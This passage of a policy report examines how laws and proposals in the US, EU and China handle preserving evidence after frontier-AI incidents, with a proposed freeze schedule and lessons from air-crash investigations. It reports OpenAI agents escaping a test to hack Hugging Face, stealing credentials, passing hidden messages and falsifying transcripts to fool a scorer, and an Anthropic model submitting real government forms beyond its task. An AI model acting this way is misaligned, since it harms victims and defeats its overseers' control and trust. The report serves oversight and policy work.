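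None of the laws specifies which evidence developers must keep, which is the main finding of *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). LaRoche also points out that the laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report. California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document it has to publish, such as its safety framework, to keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement does not cover incident evidence, such as the transcript of an agent that violated the framework.

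Illinois goes further than the others by requiring an independent audit, though only once a year. An auditor might notice that a company deletes its agents' transcripts after a week, but the law sets no retention period, so the auditor may have no grounds to object unless the company has promised in its own framework to keep them.

### The attack under the state definition

The Hugging Face attack caused no known injury and nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only category that could apply. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through that category's requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the attack was arguably not reportable.

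They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest requirement to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. Almost any gain in a model's abilities increases that risk a little, and an attack that injured nobody is far less serious than one that injures 50 people.

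The evidence of deception became much stronger in mid-August, when the outside researchers discovered the falsified transcripts, though it is debatable whether fooling an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

That discovery would have come too late for a report, because California's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, passed on 4 August. A developer may therefore have to decide whether an incident is reportable before anyone has read the records that would show whether it is. If it decides in good faith that the incident does not qualify, state AI law does not stop it from deleting those records.

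Arnold and Llerena object to the definition on similar grounds. A report is supposed to produce information about whether a model is deceptive or dangerous, but the developer needs that information to know whether it has to report.

California's government seems to accept that the definition needs to change. Executive Order N-9-26 tells a state agency to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI wants the state to go further by creating powers to compel records and testimony and requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

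Even with a better definition, SB 53 might not cover OpenAI's research model, the model that mattered most. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and OpenAI has not published the figure for this one.

### Federal steps since July 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of its four reporting triggers, including loss of control of a model, would not require injury or damage, so it would probably have covered the attack.

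The bill would be less useful for preserving evidence. A report would have to contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and later regulations would specify further contents. The office receiving the reports would have no power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents. The bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, which could block a state such as California from adding stronger investigative powers to its own law. It is not yet law, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it did not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

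The White House moved faster, but with less legal backing. In early October its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. (An executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".) At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. A company that ignored the demand would probably be more likely to lose the government's goodwill and contracts than to be fined. Prompt disclosure also does not protect records unless the new process covers them.

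The most relevant federal text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October by the national standards institute (NIST), the signals intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, the fifth of which is headed "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". According to Hoefer, the document calls on developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes. It also calls on them to write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These measures cover much of what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed, and tamper-resistant logs address a problem they encountered.

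The document also defines its trigger better than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Under that definition, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server would have counted before they reached Hugging Face. The agencies also define near misses. They exclude cases where an attacker directed the agent, for example through instructions hidden in an email. That exclusion makes sense for studying how agents misbehave on their own, but investigators need the same records in both cases and may need to read them to find out whether an attacker directed the agent.

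The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that operators discard after a task. This makes it harder for agents to leave one another messages, as OpenAI's agents did. But discarding a machine also destroys any evidence on it, so the developer has to copy the logs elsewhere first.

The practices came after Google, Meta and other companies also said over the summer that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. If so, companies could not investigate each one in depth, but they could cheaply keep every transcript and decide later which to read.

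In a memo on 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche gave companies another reason to keep records. He told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did, and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around them. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the memo suggests asking whether independent staff could rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

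The memo singles out zero data retention by AI providers. Prosecutors are to ask whether the company's decision to use it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A bank that lets an agent move money under zero retention would be wise to keep its own copy of the agent's transcripts. The risk is much lower for a company that uses a chatbot to polish press releases.

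Blanche's memo says that it creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of keeping records. Its influence comes from prosecutors' discretion. They already consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and on what terms, and the memo adds AI records to that assessment. This may do more to persuade general counsel at large companies to keep such records than a voluntary guideline from a standards institute would. But the memo matters only where prosecutors suspect a crime. It says that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, so a dangerous accident might never reach a prosecutor.

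An older federal law, section 1519 of the US criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The law covers AI transcripts as it does any other record, but like the harsher penalties in civil lawsuits, it requires intent.

### China's logs and one-hour reports

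China's relevant rules come mostly from cybersecurity law and are quicker and more general than the American ones. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, whether or not an incident has occurred. Network operators include practically any company running an online service. They must also give technical support to the police and state security agencies when those agencies investigate crimes or protect national security.

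Rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity. Companies that run critical infrastructure must report within one hour, and most others within four. The report must cover the suspected cause, any leads for tracing it, such as the attacker's route and the flaws involved, and how the operator has protected the scene of the incident. The operator must then submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

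The question about the scene is worth copying elsewhere. It requires the operator to think about evidence within hours and put an answer on record, which an official can then compare with what survives. It does not specify exactly what to preserve. If OpenAI had faced such a question on 20 July, it would have had to say which machines it was reinstalling and whether it had copied them first. Its published timeline does not make that clear.

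These rules concern damage to networks and data, so they apply more clearly to the victim of an AI attack than to the company whose agent carried it out. A Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face would clearly have to report, but it is less certain whether a developer would have to if its own systems were working normally.

Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Regulators can inspect the provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. When a user asks for AI-generated material without a visible label, a separate labelling rule requires the provider to keep logs about that user for at least six months. The 2023 measures were written mainly to address illegal content and misuse. They exempt companies that develop the technology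 without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an unreleased model in a test like OpenAI's.

Network logs also lack information that an investigator of an AI incident needs. They can show which machines connected to each other and when, but usually not what the agent was reasoning about or which model version was running. The rules provide access only to Chinese authorities, so a foreign investigator cannot use them to request the logs.

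### The duties compared

The table leaves out the October practices and the Justice Department memo because they impose no duty, and the FRONTIER Act because it is only a bill. No rule in the table expressly requires a developer to keep a model's weights for a set period after an incident.

| Rule | Trigger | What must be kept | For how long | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73(6) (postponed in practice) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | The system, free of investigative changes that could obscure the cause | Until the provider has told the authorities | National authorities |
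| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 (postponed) | None; applies to ordinary use | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 (postponed) | High-risk system goes on the market | Technical and quality documentation | 10 years | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 54 (in force) | General-purpose model goes on the market | Technical documentation | 10 years for the copy held by a foreign developer's EU representative | AI Office and national authorities |
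| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | Relevant information about the incident | Not stated | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Same as Article 55, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Documentation of the incident and its causes | At least 5 years | AI Office |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | No incident evidence specified | Not stated | State authorities receive a report |
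| US criminal code, section 1519 | Federal investigation, under way or foreseen | Any record, if the aim of destroying it would be to obstruct | Not stated | Federal investigators, under their ordinary powers |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | None; applies to ordinary operation | Network logs | At least 6 months | Police, state security and internet regulators |
| China's generative AI measures | Provider finds a user breaking the law | Relevant records | Not stated | Regulators |

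## Proposals for a preservation rule: trigger, contents and duration

No current law specifies exactly which evidence the developer of a frontier model must keep after a serious incident. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara asks legislators to specify the data developers must preserve. Kara also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The brief calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, which could use only the data developers had preserved.

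### What to keep

Two papers on investigating AI systems offer most of what a list of evidence to preserve would need. Ezell and colleagues start from the causes an investigator might have to test. They ask for three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation together with access to the system, and details of the tools an agent used. They separate what goes into an incident report from what the developer keeps in case someone asks for it. The report can contain redacted logs, while the developer stores the complete ones.

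Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish investigators by what they can access. A white-box investigator has the weights and training records. A grey-box investigator, typically a company using someone else's model, has logs, prompts and tool records. A black-box investigator sees only inputs, outputs and timing. The paper sets out how each type of investigator should collect, preserve, analyse and report evidence.

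| Evidence | Ezell and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and reasoning text | Complete records for every component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers | Server logs and agent traces, plus the full text the model received |
| The model | Exact version and settings; secure access to the model in severe cases | Hashed and signed weights; saved checkpoints |
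| Training | Descriptions of the data, feedback and methods; a log of changes for each version | The training data themselves, with the settings and the process that used them |
| Tools | What the agent attempted, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after | Records of tool calls; network traffic, if someone was capturing it |
| Documents the agent could search | The material it actually received | A dated copy of the whole collection |

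The two papers differ most on training records, where a description is much cheaper to keep than the data. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of a corrupted financial assistant, the provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and can report this with high confidence. The firm using the assistant can show that a suspect document in its own collection does not reproduce the behaviour, which supports only a medium-confidence finding. The regulator, working from outputs, cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what it was given. A written summary of the training data would not have revealed the poisoned examples, so a rule that accepts summaries would make such a cause almost impossible to prove.

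Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "model version attestation" for a timestamped link between an output and the exact model that produced it. A developer's server could provide this by sending each answer with a signed receipt containing hashes of the model, its settings and the documents it could search. The user would then hold evidence from before the incident, and the receipt would reveal nothing about the weights. The signature would show that nobody had altered the receipt since the server issued it, but a dishonest developer or a compromised server could sign a false one. The paper describes attestation as a capability the field still lacks, and its whole process as an initial framework that nobody has tested on a body of real investigations.

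### Routine retention and a temporary freeze

A rule can require developers to keep certain records at all times, or only to stop deleting them after an incident (a freeze). A freeze is cheaper and intrudes less on privacy, but it preserves only records that still exist. The first known message on the OpenAI agents' improvised board dates from 12 May 2026, and the alert that led to the discovery of the Hugging Face attack came 68 days later, on 19 July. If OpenAI had been deleting transcripts after 30 days, a freeze on the day of the alert would have saved no transcripts from before 19 June.

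Ezell and colleagues combine the two approaches. Developers would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They could keep logs longer from the outset where an agent helps with financial decisions, makes purchases or handles information about weapons. The paper cites as a model Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. A company with such a policy could apply the same extension when its own model breaks the rules.

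The freeze should also expire automatically. In New York, OpenAI had to set aside users' deleted conversations for 136 days because the order had no end date and the parties took months to agree on one. If a freeze lapses after a month unless somebody outside the company renews it, whoever wants the evidence has to say which records they need and why. US law already has a similar freeze in section 2703(f) of the criminal code, which requires communications and cloud companies to preserve records for 90 days at the government's request, before any court order. The government can renew the request for another 90 days. Congress wrote the provision for customers' records, so it fits an AI developer's internal tests poorly.

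### Who can start the freeze

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that when an AI system breaks out of its developer's control, the company currently decides how, when and what to report. If only the developer could trigger the preservation rule, it would have the same discretion over the evidence. But the developer is often the only party that knows about the incident, so the rule must leave as little as possible to the developer's judgment.

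RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry's safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, so they offer little help in defining a trigger for preservation. A preservation rule could avoid the question of severity by naming events that an engineer or a monitoring program can recognise at once, such as an agent gaining administrator rights nobody gave it, reaching an outside address that is not on the permitted list, or altering a log. Use of the emergency stop should also count. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that accidental losses of control call for automated circuit-breakers, which would cut an agent off without waiting for a person. The circuit-breaker should also freeze the records when it stops the agent, because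 routine deletion would continue if the freeze had to wait for a lawyer.

Victims also need a way to start the freeze, even when they don't know who attacked them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's decisive alert, without knowing whose agents were responsible. A regulator could have sent the dates, network addresses and account names to the main developers and cloud companies, each of which would have searched its records and frozen any matches. OpenAI might not have recognised itself in the notice, but Hugging Face's investigation did find the name of OpenAI's package server. A rival could abuse such notices, but the damage would be limited if each one had to identify particular accounts or machines and expired within weeks.

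A regulator should also be able to trigger preservation on its own, but it should not be the only body that can. Wei and Heim (2026), who reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, write that regulators sometimes avoid soliciting incident reports that might reflect badly on them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would involve a government agency in revising a developer's safety procedures after an incident, which would give the agency its own reason to want the records kept.

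A foreign government could send its preservation request to the authority in the developer's home country, which would have to pass it on within hours. This is a much smaller demand on the home country than a request for access, because no data is handed over. But if the developer replied that it had found matching records, a hostile government would learn that a secret model had been running on certain dates. The reply should therefore confirm only that the developer has received the request and complied with it.

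### Near misses

Kara's brief would require companies to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, would leave most near misses to voluntary reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad mandatory triggers could make serious reports harder to spot and discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

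That worry is reasonable for reports, because somebody has to read them. It applies much less to preservation, because most of the frozen records would expire unread. A rule could therefore require records to be frozen even after near misses, but require reports only for more serious events.

One of Anthropic's cases shows how much argument this would avoid. As Hoefer describes it, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Judged by its consequences, this was at most a near miss, but it was arguably a full control incident under the definitions in the federal incident practices of October 2026, because the model exceeded the scope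 of its task. Lawyers could debate the classification for weeks, and a 30-day deletion schedule would have erased the May transcripts before anyone could compare them with the August applications.

### Cloud companies, deployers and victims

Most proposals focus on developers, but some of the best evidence of the Hugging Face attack was on a machine that a customer had rented from Modal. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, where reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies because knowledge of harm is scattered among them.

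Models that anyone can download make evidence harder to preserve. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The model's developer would have no logs of such an attack. The evidence would be on the infected machines and in the records of the networks that connect them, where a rule for frontier developers would not protect it.

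A cloud company could be required to copy the disk of a compromised machine before its customer closes it. A deployer could keep its prompts, its tool records and the documents its agent searched. Victims are a harder case because a small company that has just been attacked should not face a fine for repairing its systems too quickly. It would be fairer to require a victim that triggers a freeze at the developer to preserve its own matching logs. Governments have barely begun to settle how to divide these duties. NIST, the US standards institute, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists both evidence collection and the split of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

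### A worked schedule

The schedule below is the author's own, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes that developers routinely keep agent transcripts from internal tests for 90 days and those from customer use for 30 days. The freeze covers everything within its scope that still exists when the trigger occurs.

| Deadline after the trigger | What to freeze | Who freezes it | When to release it |
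|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Transcripts, agents' messages, and network, access and tool logs from the affected systems | Developer, deployer and cloud company | Day 30, unless renewed |
| 1 hour | The disks of affected machines, and their memory where possible, before anyone resets them | Whoever runs the machines | Day 30, unless renewed |
| 1 hour | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and settings in use | Developer | After 5 years |
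| 1 day | A sealed copy of each model involved, the code connecting it to its tools, and the documents it could search | Developer and deployer | Day 90 if no investigation has begun, otherwise one year after it ends |
| 1 day | A signed list of evidence already lost, altered or destroyed | Everyone under the duty | After 5 years |
| 1 week | Full checkpoints from the start and end of each training stage, training code, reward signals, the data from suspect stages, and compute records | Developer and cloud company | Day 90, unless an investigator asks for them |

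An authority outside the company could renew a freeze for 90 days at a time, naming the records it still needs. After two renewals, it would have to show that an investigation or court case was open.

The evidence that disappears fastest has the earliest deadline. A freeze usually cannot save the most short-lived kinds in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's ranking, such as the chips' working memory, unless the operator was already recording them, so the one-hour deadline mainly protects logs and disks. Weights and training data are more stable, and most companies would need a few days to find the right copies.

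*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a similar start. Its heading for the first six hours, when staff may know only that something odd has happened, is "Preserve before interpreting". Xiyue presents the idea as an early draft for criticism, but it fits how OpenAI's staff saved the package server's storage on 5 July.

If the takeover of that server had started this schedule, the 90 days of routine transcripts would have reached back to 6 April, before the first known message board. Outside investigators, who received only one transcript from before 6 July, could have asked for the rest. The signed list would have required OpenAI to say within a day what had happened to the messages on the old server, which published accounts still disagree about.

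The case also shows that a 30-day freeze is too short without renewal. A freeze starting with the alert of 19 July would have lapsed on 18 August, two days after the outside team's last visit and eight days before the team published. An investigator would have had to request an extension while still examining the evidence.

### Cost and privacy

In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, the sealed weights of two models take up 4 terabytes and ten full checkpoints take up another 140. Storing them at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month would cost $2,880 a month, or about $35,000 a year. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used computing worth more than ten times as much. Repeated triggers need not multiply the storage cost, because a developer can use the same sealed copy of a model for all the incidents that involve it.

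The estimate leaves out training data and staff time, which could cost far more. It also depends on choosing the right ten checkpoints in the first week, when nobody knows which stage of training caused the problem. If the behaviour emerged gradually during a stage, the checkpoints from the start and end of that stage would show that it had appeared but not when. For small companies, the greatest expense may be building a system that can suspend deletion selectively.

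Privacy is a smaller problem for internal tests than for consumer products because test records contain few conversations with customers. Many of the 2026 escapes happened during such tests. The records may still contain other people's confidential data. OpenAI's agents had stolen credentials and private datasets from Hugging Face, so a sealed archive of their work could include copies of both. Victims can revoke stolen credentials, but they have no similar way to make a copied dataset useless.

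Customers' transcripts are harder to justify keeping. Sealing them protects users from curious employees and, if the encryption holds, from thieves, but not necessarily from other courts. Once a company has preserved a million conversations, someone in an unrelated lawsuit can ask for them, as the publishers did in New York. The law creating the duty could bar any use except safety investigations, but it would not bind a foreign court. Where customers have zero data retention, the company has no transcripts to preserve. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible and suggest restricting which customers qualify for zero retention. For agents that can move money or change other people's systems, a better condition would be that customers keep the transcripts themselves.

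### Keeping a dangerous model

A developer might object that it is safest to delete a model that has just attacked another company. Encrypting a preserved copy and splitting the key would reduce the risk of theft.

The duty to keep weights adds little danger for most models, because the developer would have kept them anyway. It adds more when the developer sincerely wants to destroy a model, for example one that turns out to be unusually good at designing pathogens. Encryption cannot make a stored copy as safe as a deleted one, and security measures that keep out thieves also delay investigators. A rule could allow early destruction with the consent of an outside authority after investigators had tested the model, but nobody could then run tests that were only thought of later.

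### Stopping the agent without destroying the evidence

The most serious objection is the conflict with containment, since no investigation is worth letting an attack continue. The federal practices list the collection of evidence fifth and the shutdown of unwanted activity sixth. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, joins the two with the word "then". Responders who followed that order literally might copy files while an agent was still breaking into someone's network. NIST, NSA and CISA probably did not intend this, because they want developers to build ways to block or terminate an agent rapidly, and they tell readers to consult all ten practices throughout an incident.

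Most actions that stop an agent do not destroy evidence. Disconnecting a machine from the network stops an attack on outsiders and leaves the disk unchanged. Pausing a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares hardware with others, stops the agent and can preserve the machine's memory. Cancelling stolen passwords usually leaves the logs intact. Evidence is lost mainly during the repair that follows. A workable rule would let responders disconnect and pause agents immediately but require them to copy the evidence before starting repairs.

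Copying a 2-terabyte disk at one gigabyte per second takes just over half an hour. That delay is tolerable for an isolated test cluster, but may not be for a hospital whose systems are down or a company that has to rebuild hundreds of machines at once. Agents that control a machine could also interfere with any copying program running on it, so responders would have to copy the disk from outside. Some agents may also have left copies of themselves on machines nobody has found yet, so a pause in one place could give responders a false sense of safety.

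The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies. Responders could destroy evidence if waiting would probably cause further harm, provided they recorded what they destroyed and why on the signed list in the schedule. A company could abuse the exception, but it would have to put a false explanation on record within a day, before it knew what was in the other parties' logs.

### Whether companies would log less

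A duty to freeze existing records rewards companies that have few of them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that one way to frustrate an AI investigation is to use logging practices that suppress useful traces. A developer could benefit without turning its logs off if it stopped recording the time of each action, kept a summary of the model's reasoning text instead of the original, or discussed awkward test results by phone.

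Developers' own need for records would limit how much they cut back on record-keeping. They use transcripts to find faults, monitor agents and improve training, and OpenAI could trace the growth of cheating in its models only because it had records of millions of runs. They would probably cut most from records that help investigators more than engineers. A minimum logging standard would prevent much of this, since a missing transcript would itself be a violation. But the standard could not easily cover what employees choose to write down about risks, which is often the best evidence of what a company knew.

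A safe harbour gives a company an incentive to comply by protecting it from specified penalties if it does what the law requires. Kara recommends pilot safe harbour schemes to encourage early, candid reporting. Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary American scheme, the gold standard. The aviation regulator handed its administration to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, can guarantee anonymity and offers some protection from liability. Wei and Heim found that systems seldom succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information.

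Anonymity would be hard to reproduce in AI. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report that an unreleased research model had escaped from a hacking test would identify its developer to anyone in the field. A safe harbour for AI would therefore have to rely on protection from penalties. If that protection covered the incident itself, a developer could avoid the consequences of recklessness by reporting promptly.

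A narrower version could protect the act of preserving. A company that froze the evidence on time would face no penalty for having misjudged whether the incident was reportable, and regulators could not treat the freeze as an admission of fault. Victims could still claim compensation, and deleting frozen records would remain punishable. This would remove one reason to hesitate in the first hour, but it would not reassure a company that mainly fears what the transcripts contain. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing exposes them to new duties, and a lawyer who expects the transcripts to reach a jury may similarly advise a company to limit what it records. For such companies, the rule would have to rely mainly on the minimum logging standard to ensure that records exist.

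## Air accidents: recorders, custody and the right of other states to take part

International rules require large aircraft to carry flight recorders, so an airline that fears what investigators might find cannot choose to record less. A separate set of rules, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), sets out in advance which country investigates an accident, which others may join and what they may see. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, first adopted Annex 13 in 1951 under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international flying. The provision numbers below refer to the current 13th edition, dated July 2024.

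Most of the annex consists of standards, which governments "shall" follow, and the rest is recommended practices, which they "should" follow. Under Article 38 of the convention, a government can depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO. A few core duties are in the convention itself, so no government can opt out of them. Article 26 requires the country where a foreign aircraft has a fatal accident to hold an inquiry, let the country that registered the aircraft send observers, and give that country the findings.

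### From the crash site to the final report

The country where an accident happens, called the state of occurrence, must open an investigation, though it may delegate the work to another country (5.1). It must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft and its contents in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs them (3.3). That includes photographing anything that might disappear and keeping out looters. This duty begins when the accident happens and does not depend on a request or court order.

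The state of occurrence must quickly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft (4.1). Any of them can ask for the evidence to be left undisturbed until their representative has inspected it (3.4). The state of occurrence must comply as far as practicable, but it may move wreckage to free people, prevent a fire or remove a danger to the public.

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which logs readings such as engine speeds and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder. The investigating country must arrange for both to be read "without delay" (5.7). If it lacks the equipment, it should use another country's laboratory (5.7.1). ICAO's guidance is that one laboratory should read both recorders, because each helps to check the other, and that nobody should power them up or copy them beforehand. Tesla's service centre apparently did this with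 the Autopilot computer from the Key Largo crash. If prosecutors also want a recorder, a court official can carry it to the laboratory, so the court keeps custody while engineers read the data (note to 5.10).

The countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative to take part in the investigation (5.18). So may any country that provides information, facilities or experts on request (5.23), though the investigating country can limit its role. Representatives can bring advisers, including engineers from the manufacturer (5.20). A country that only lost citizens in the accident has much weaker rights:

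| | Accredited representative (5.25) | Expert from a country whose citizens died or were seriously injured (5.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Accident site | May visit | May visit |
| Wreckage | May examine it | No right |
| Witnesses | May obtain their information and suggest questions | No right |
| Recorders | May take part in the read-out | No right |
| Documents | Copies of everything pertinent | Facts approved for public release, and news of progress |
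| Findings | May join discussions of the causes | No right |
| Report | Own country may comment on the draft (6.3) | Copy of the final report |

In return, representatives must share what they know and may not reveal findings without the investigating country's consent (5.26).

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability (3.1). The annex therefore restricts other uses of certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions (5.12). The reasoning is that people will stop speaking openly to investigators if their words are used in court. A court may still obtain a record if it needs the record to establish an important fact and a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. One factor in that decision is whether the record points to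 gross negligence or a crime. Raw readings from the flight data recorder are not on the list of protected records.

### Flight 752: the suspect led the investigation

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days. It then led the investigation into its own forces' actions because it was the state of occurrence.

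The Government of Canada's *Flight PS752* (2020), a report by a special adviser to the prime minister, describes how Iran handled the evidence. Unverified press photographs showed bulldozers at the site by 10 January. When Canadian investigators visited a few days later, they found much of the site dismantled and the wreckage moved elsewhere. Iran had recovered both recorders quickly but did not have them read for more than six months. The pandemic explains only part of that delay, because nine weeks passed before it restricted travel. In August 2020 Iran sent Canada a read-out report that the TSB (2020), Canada's transport safety board, called "a brief summary" of the recordings.

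Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents but had not registered, operated or built the aircraft. Iran refused its repeated requests for accredited status. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, acknowledge that Iran gave the TSB more access than the rules required. TSB staff examined the wreckage and attended the read-out in Paris, but they could not listen to the voice recording or work directly with the flight data. Canada saw the draft report only because Ukraine, which had full rights, asked it for technical help.

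Iran said the crew of a mobile missile launcher had misaligned it by 107 degrees, mistaken the airliner for an incoming threat and fired without permission. Fox and Van Themsche found this plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. They concluded that the report "says what happened, but doesn't address the why". Iran's investigators maintained that military activities were outside the scope of Annex 13. The text favours Canada's view that they were within it, because it requires a government to give investigators unrestricted access to all available evidence (5.4.3), with no exception for the armed forces. But no outsider had the power to search a missile unit. A forensic team set up by the Government of Canada later studied classified intelligence but acknowledged that only Iran had full access to the evidence and witnesses.

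Legal action has been slow. In January 2024 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran before ICAO's governing council. The council accepted jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2025). The original case is on hold during the appeal, according to *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline by the victims' families' group PS752 Justice. The case concerns the use of weapons against a civil aircraft, so even if the four states win, they might not obtain the missing records.

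### Flight 5735: the data came out through another country

China Eastern flight 5735 dived into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. China was the state of occurrence, registry and operator. The United States took part because American companies had made the Boeing 737 and its engines. Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reports that the impact broke the aircraft into about 40,000 pieces, but that both recorders survived with heavy damage. Four engineers from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and six Chinese officials worked on the recorders together, according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*. Their report is dated 1 July 2022.

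By May 2026 China had still not published a final report, citing national security, according to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026). The NTSB's policy is not to release reports on investigations led by other countries. However, US law keeps the NTSB's own records closed only until the investigating country reports or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first, as NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* explains. Because of this law, the United States had notified ICAO that it would depart from the confidentiality rules in 5.26 and 6.2. In March 2024 an NTSB investigator, Sathya Silva, warned her Chinese counterpart that the two years were about to end. In her email, reproduced in *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, she said she would prefer China to publish the data itself as part of its final report.

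The NTSB released the recorder report on 1 May 2026 in response to a public records request. It shows that both engines' fuel switches moved to the cutoff position within about a second at 29,000 feet. A safety consultant quoted in the Associated Press's *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle* (2026) says someone probably moved them deliberately, because the levers lock in place. The control wheel then moved back and forth, which a former US investigator thought looked like a struggle. The flight data recorder lost power and stopped at about 26,000 feet, but the voice recorder had a battery and kept running. The NTSB has released no transcript, and US law forbids it to release the recording itself. The public has good evidence of how the controls moved but no official account of who moved them or why.

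The data became public because a second country had a copy and its law limited how long the data could stay secret. An AI agreement could set a similar time limit. The drawback is that a government may choose which foreign laboratory reads its recorders, and a government that wants to keep the results private now has a reason to avoid the laboratory in Washington.

### What a government can still refuse

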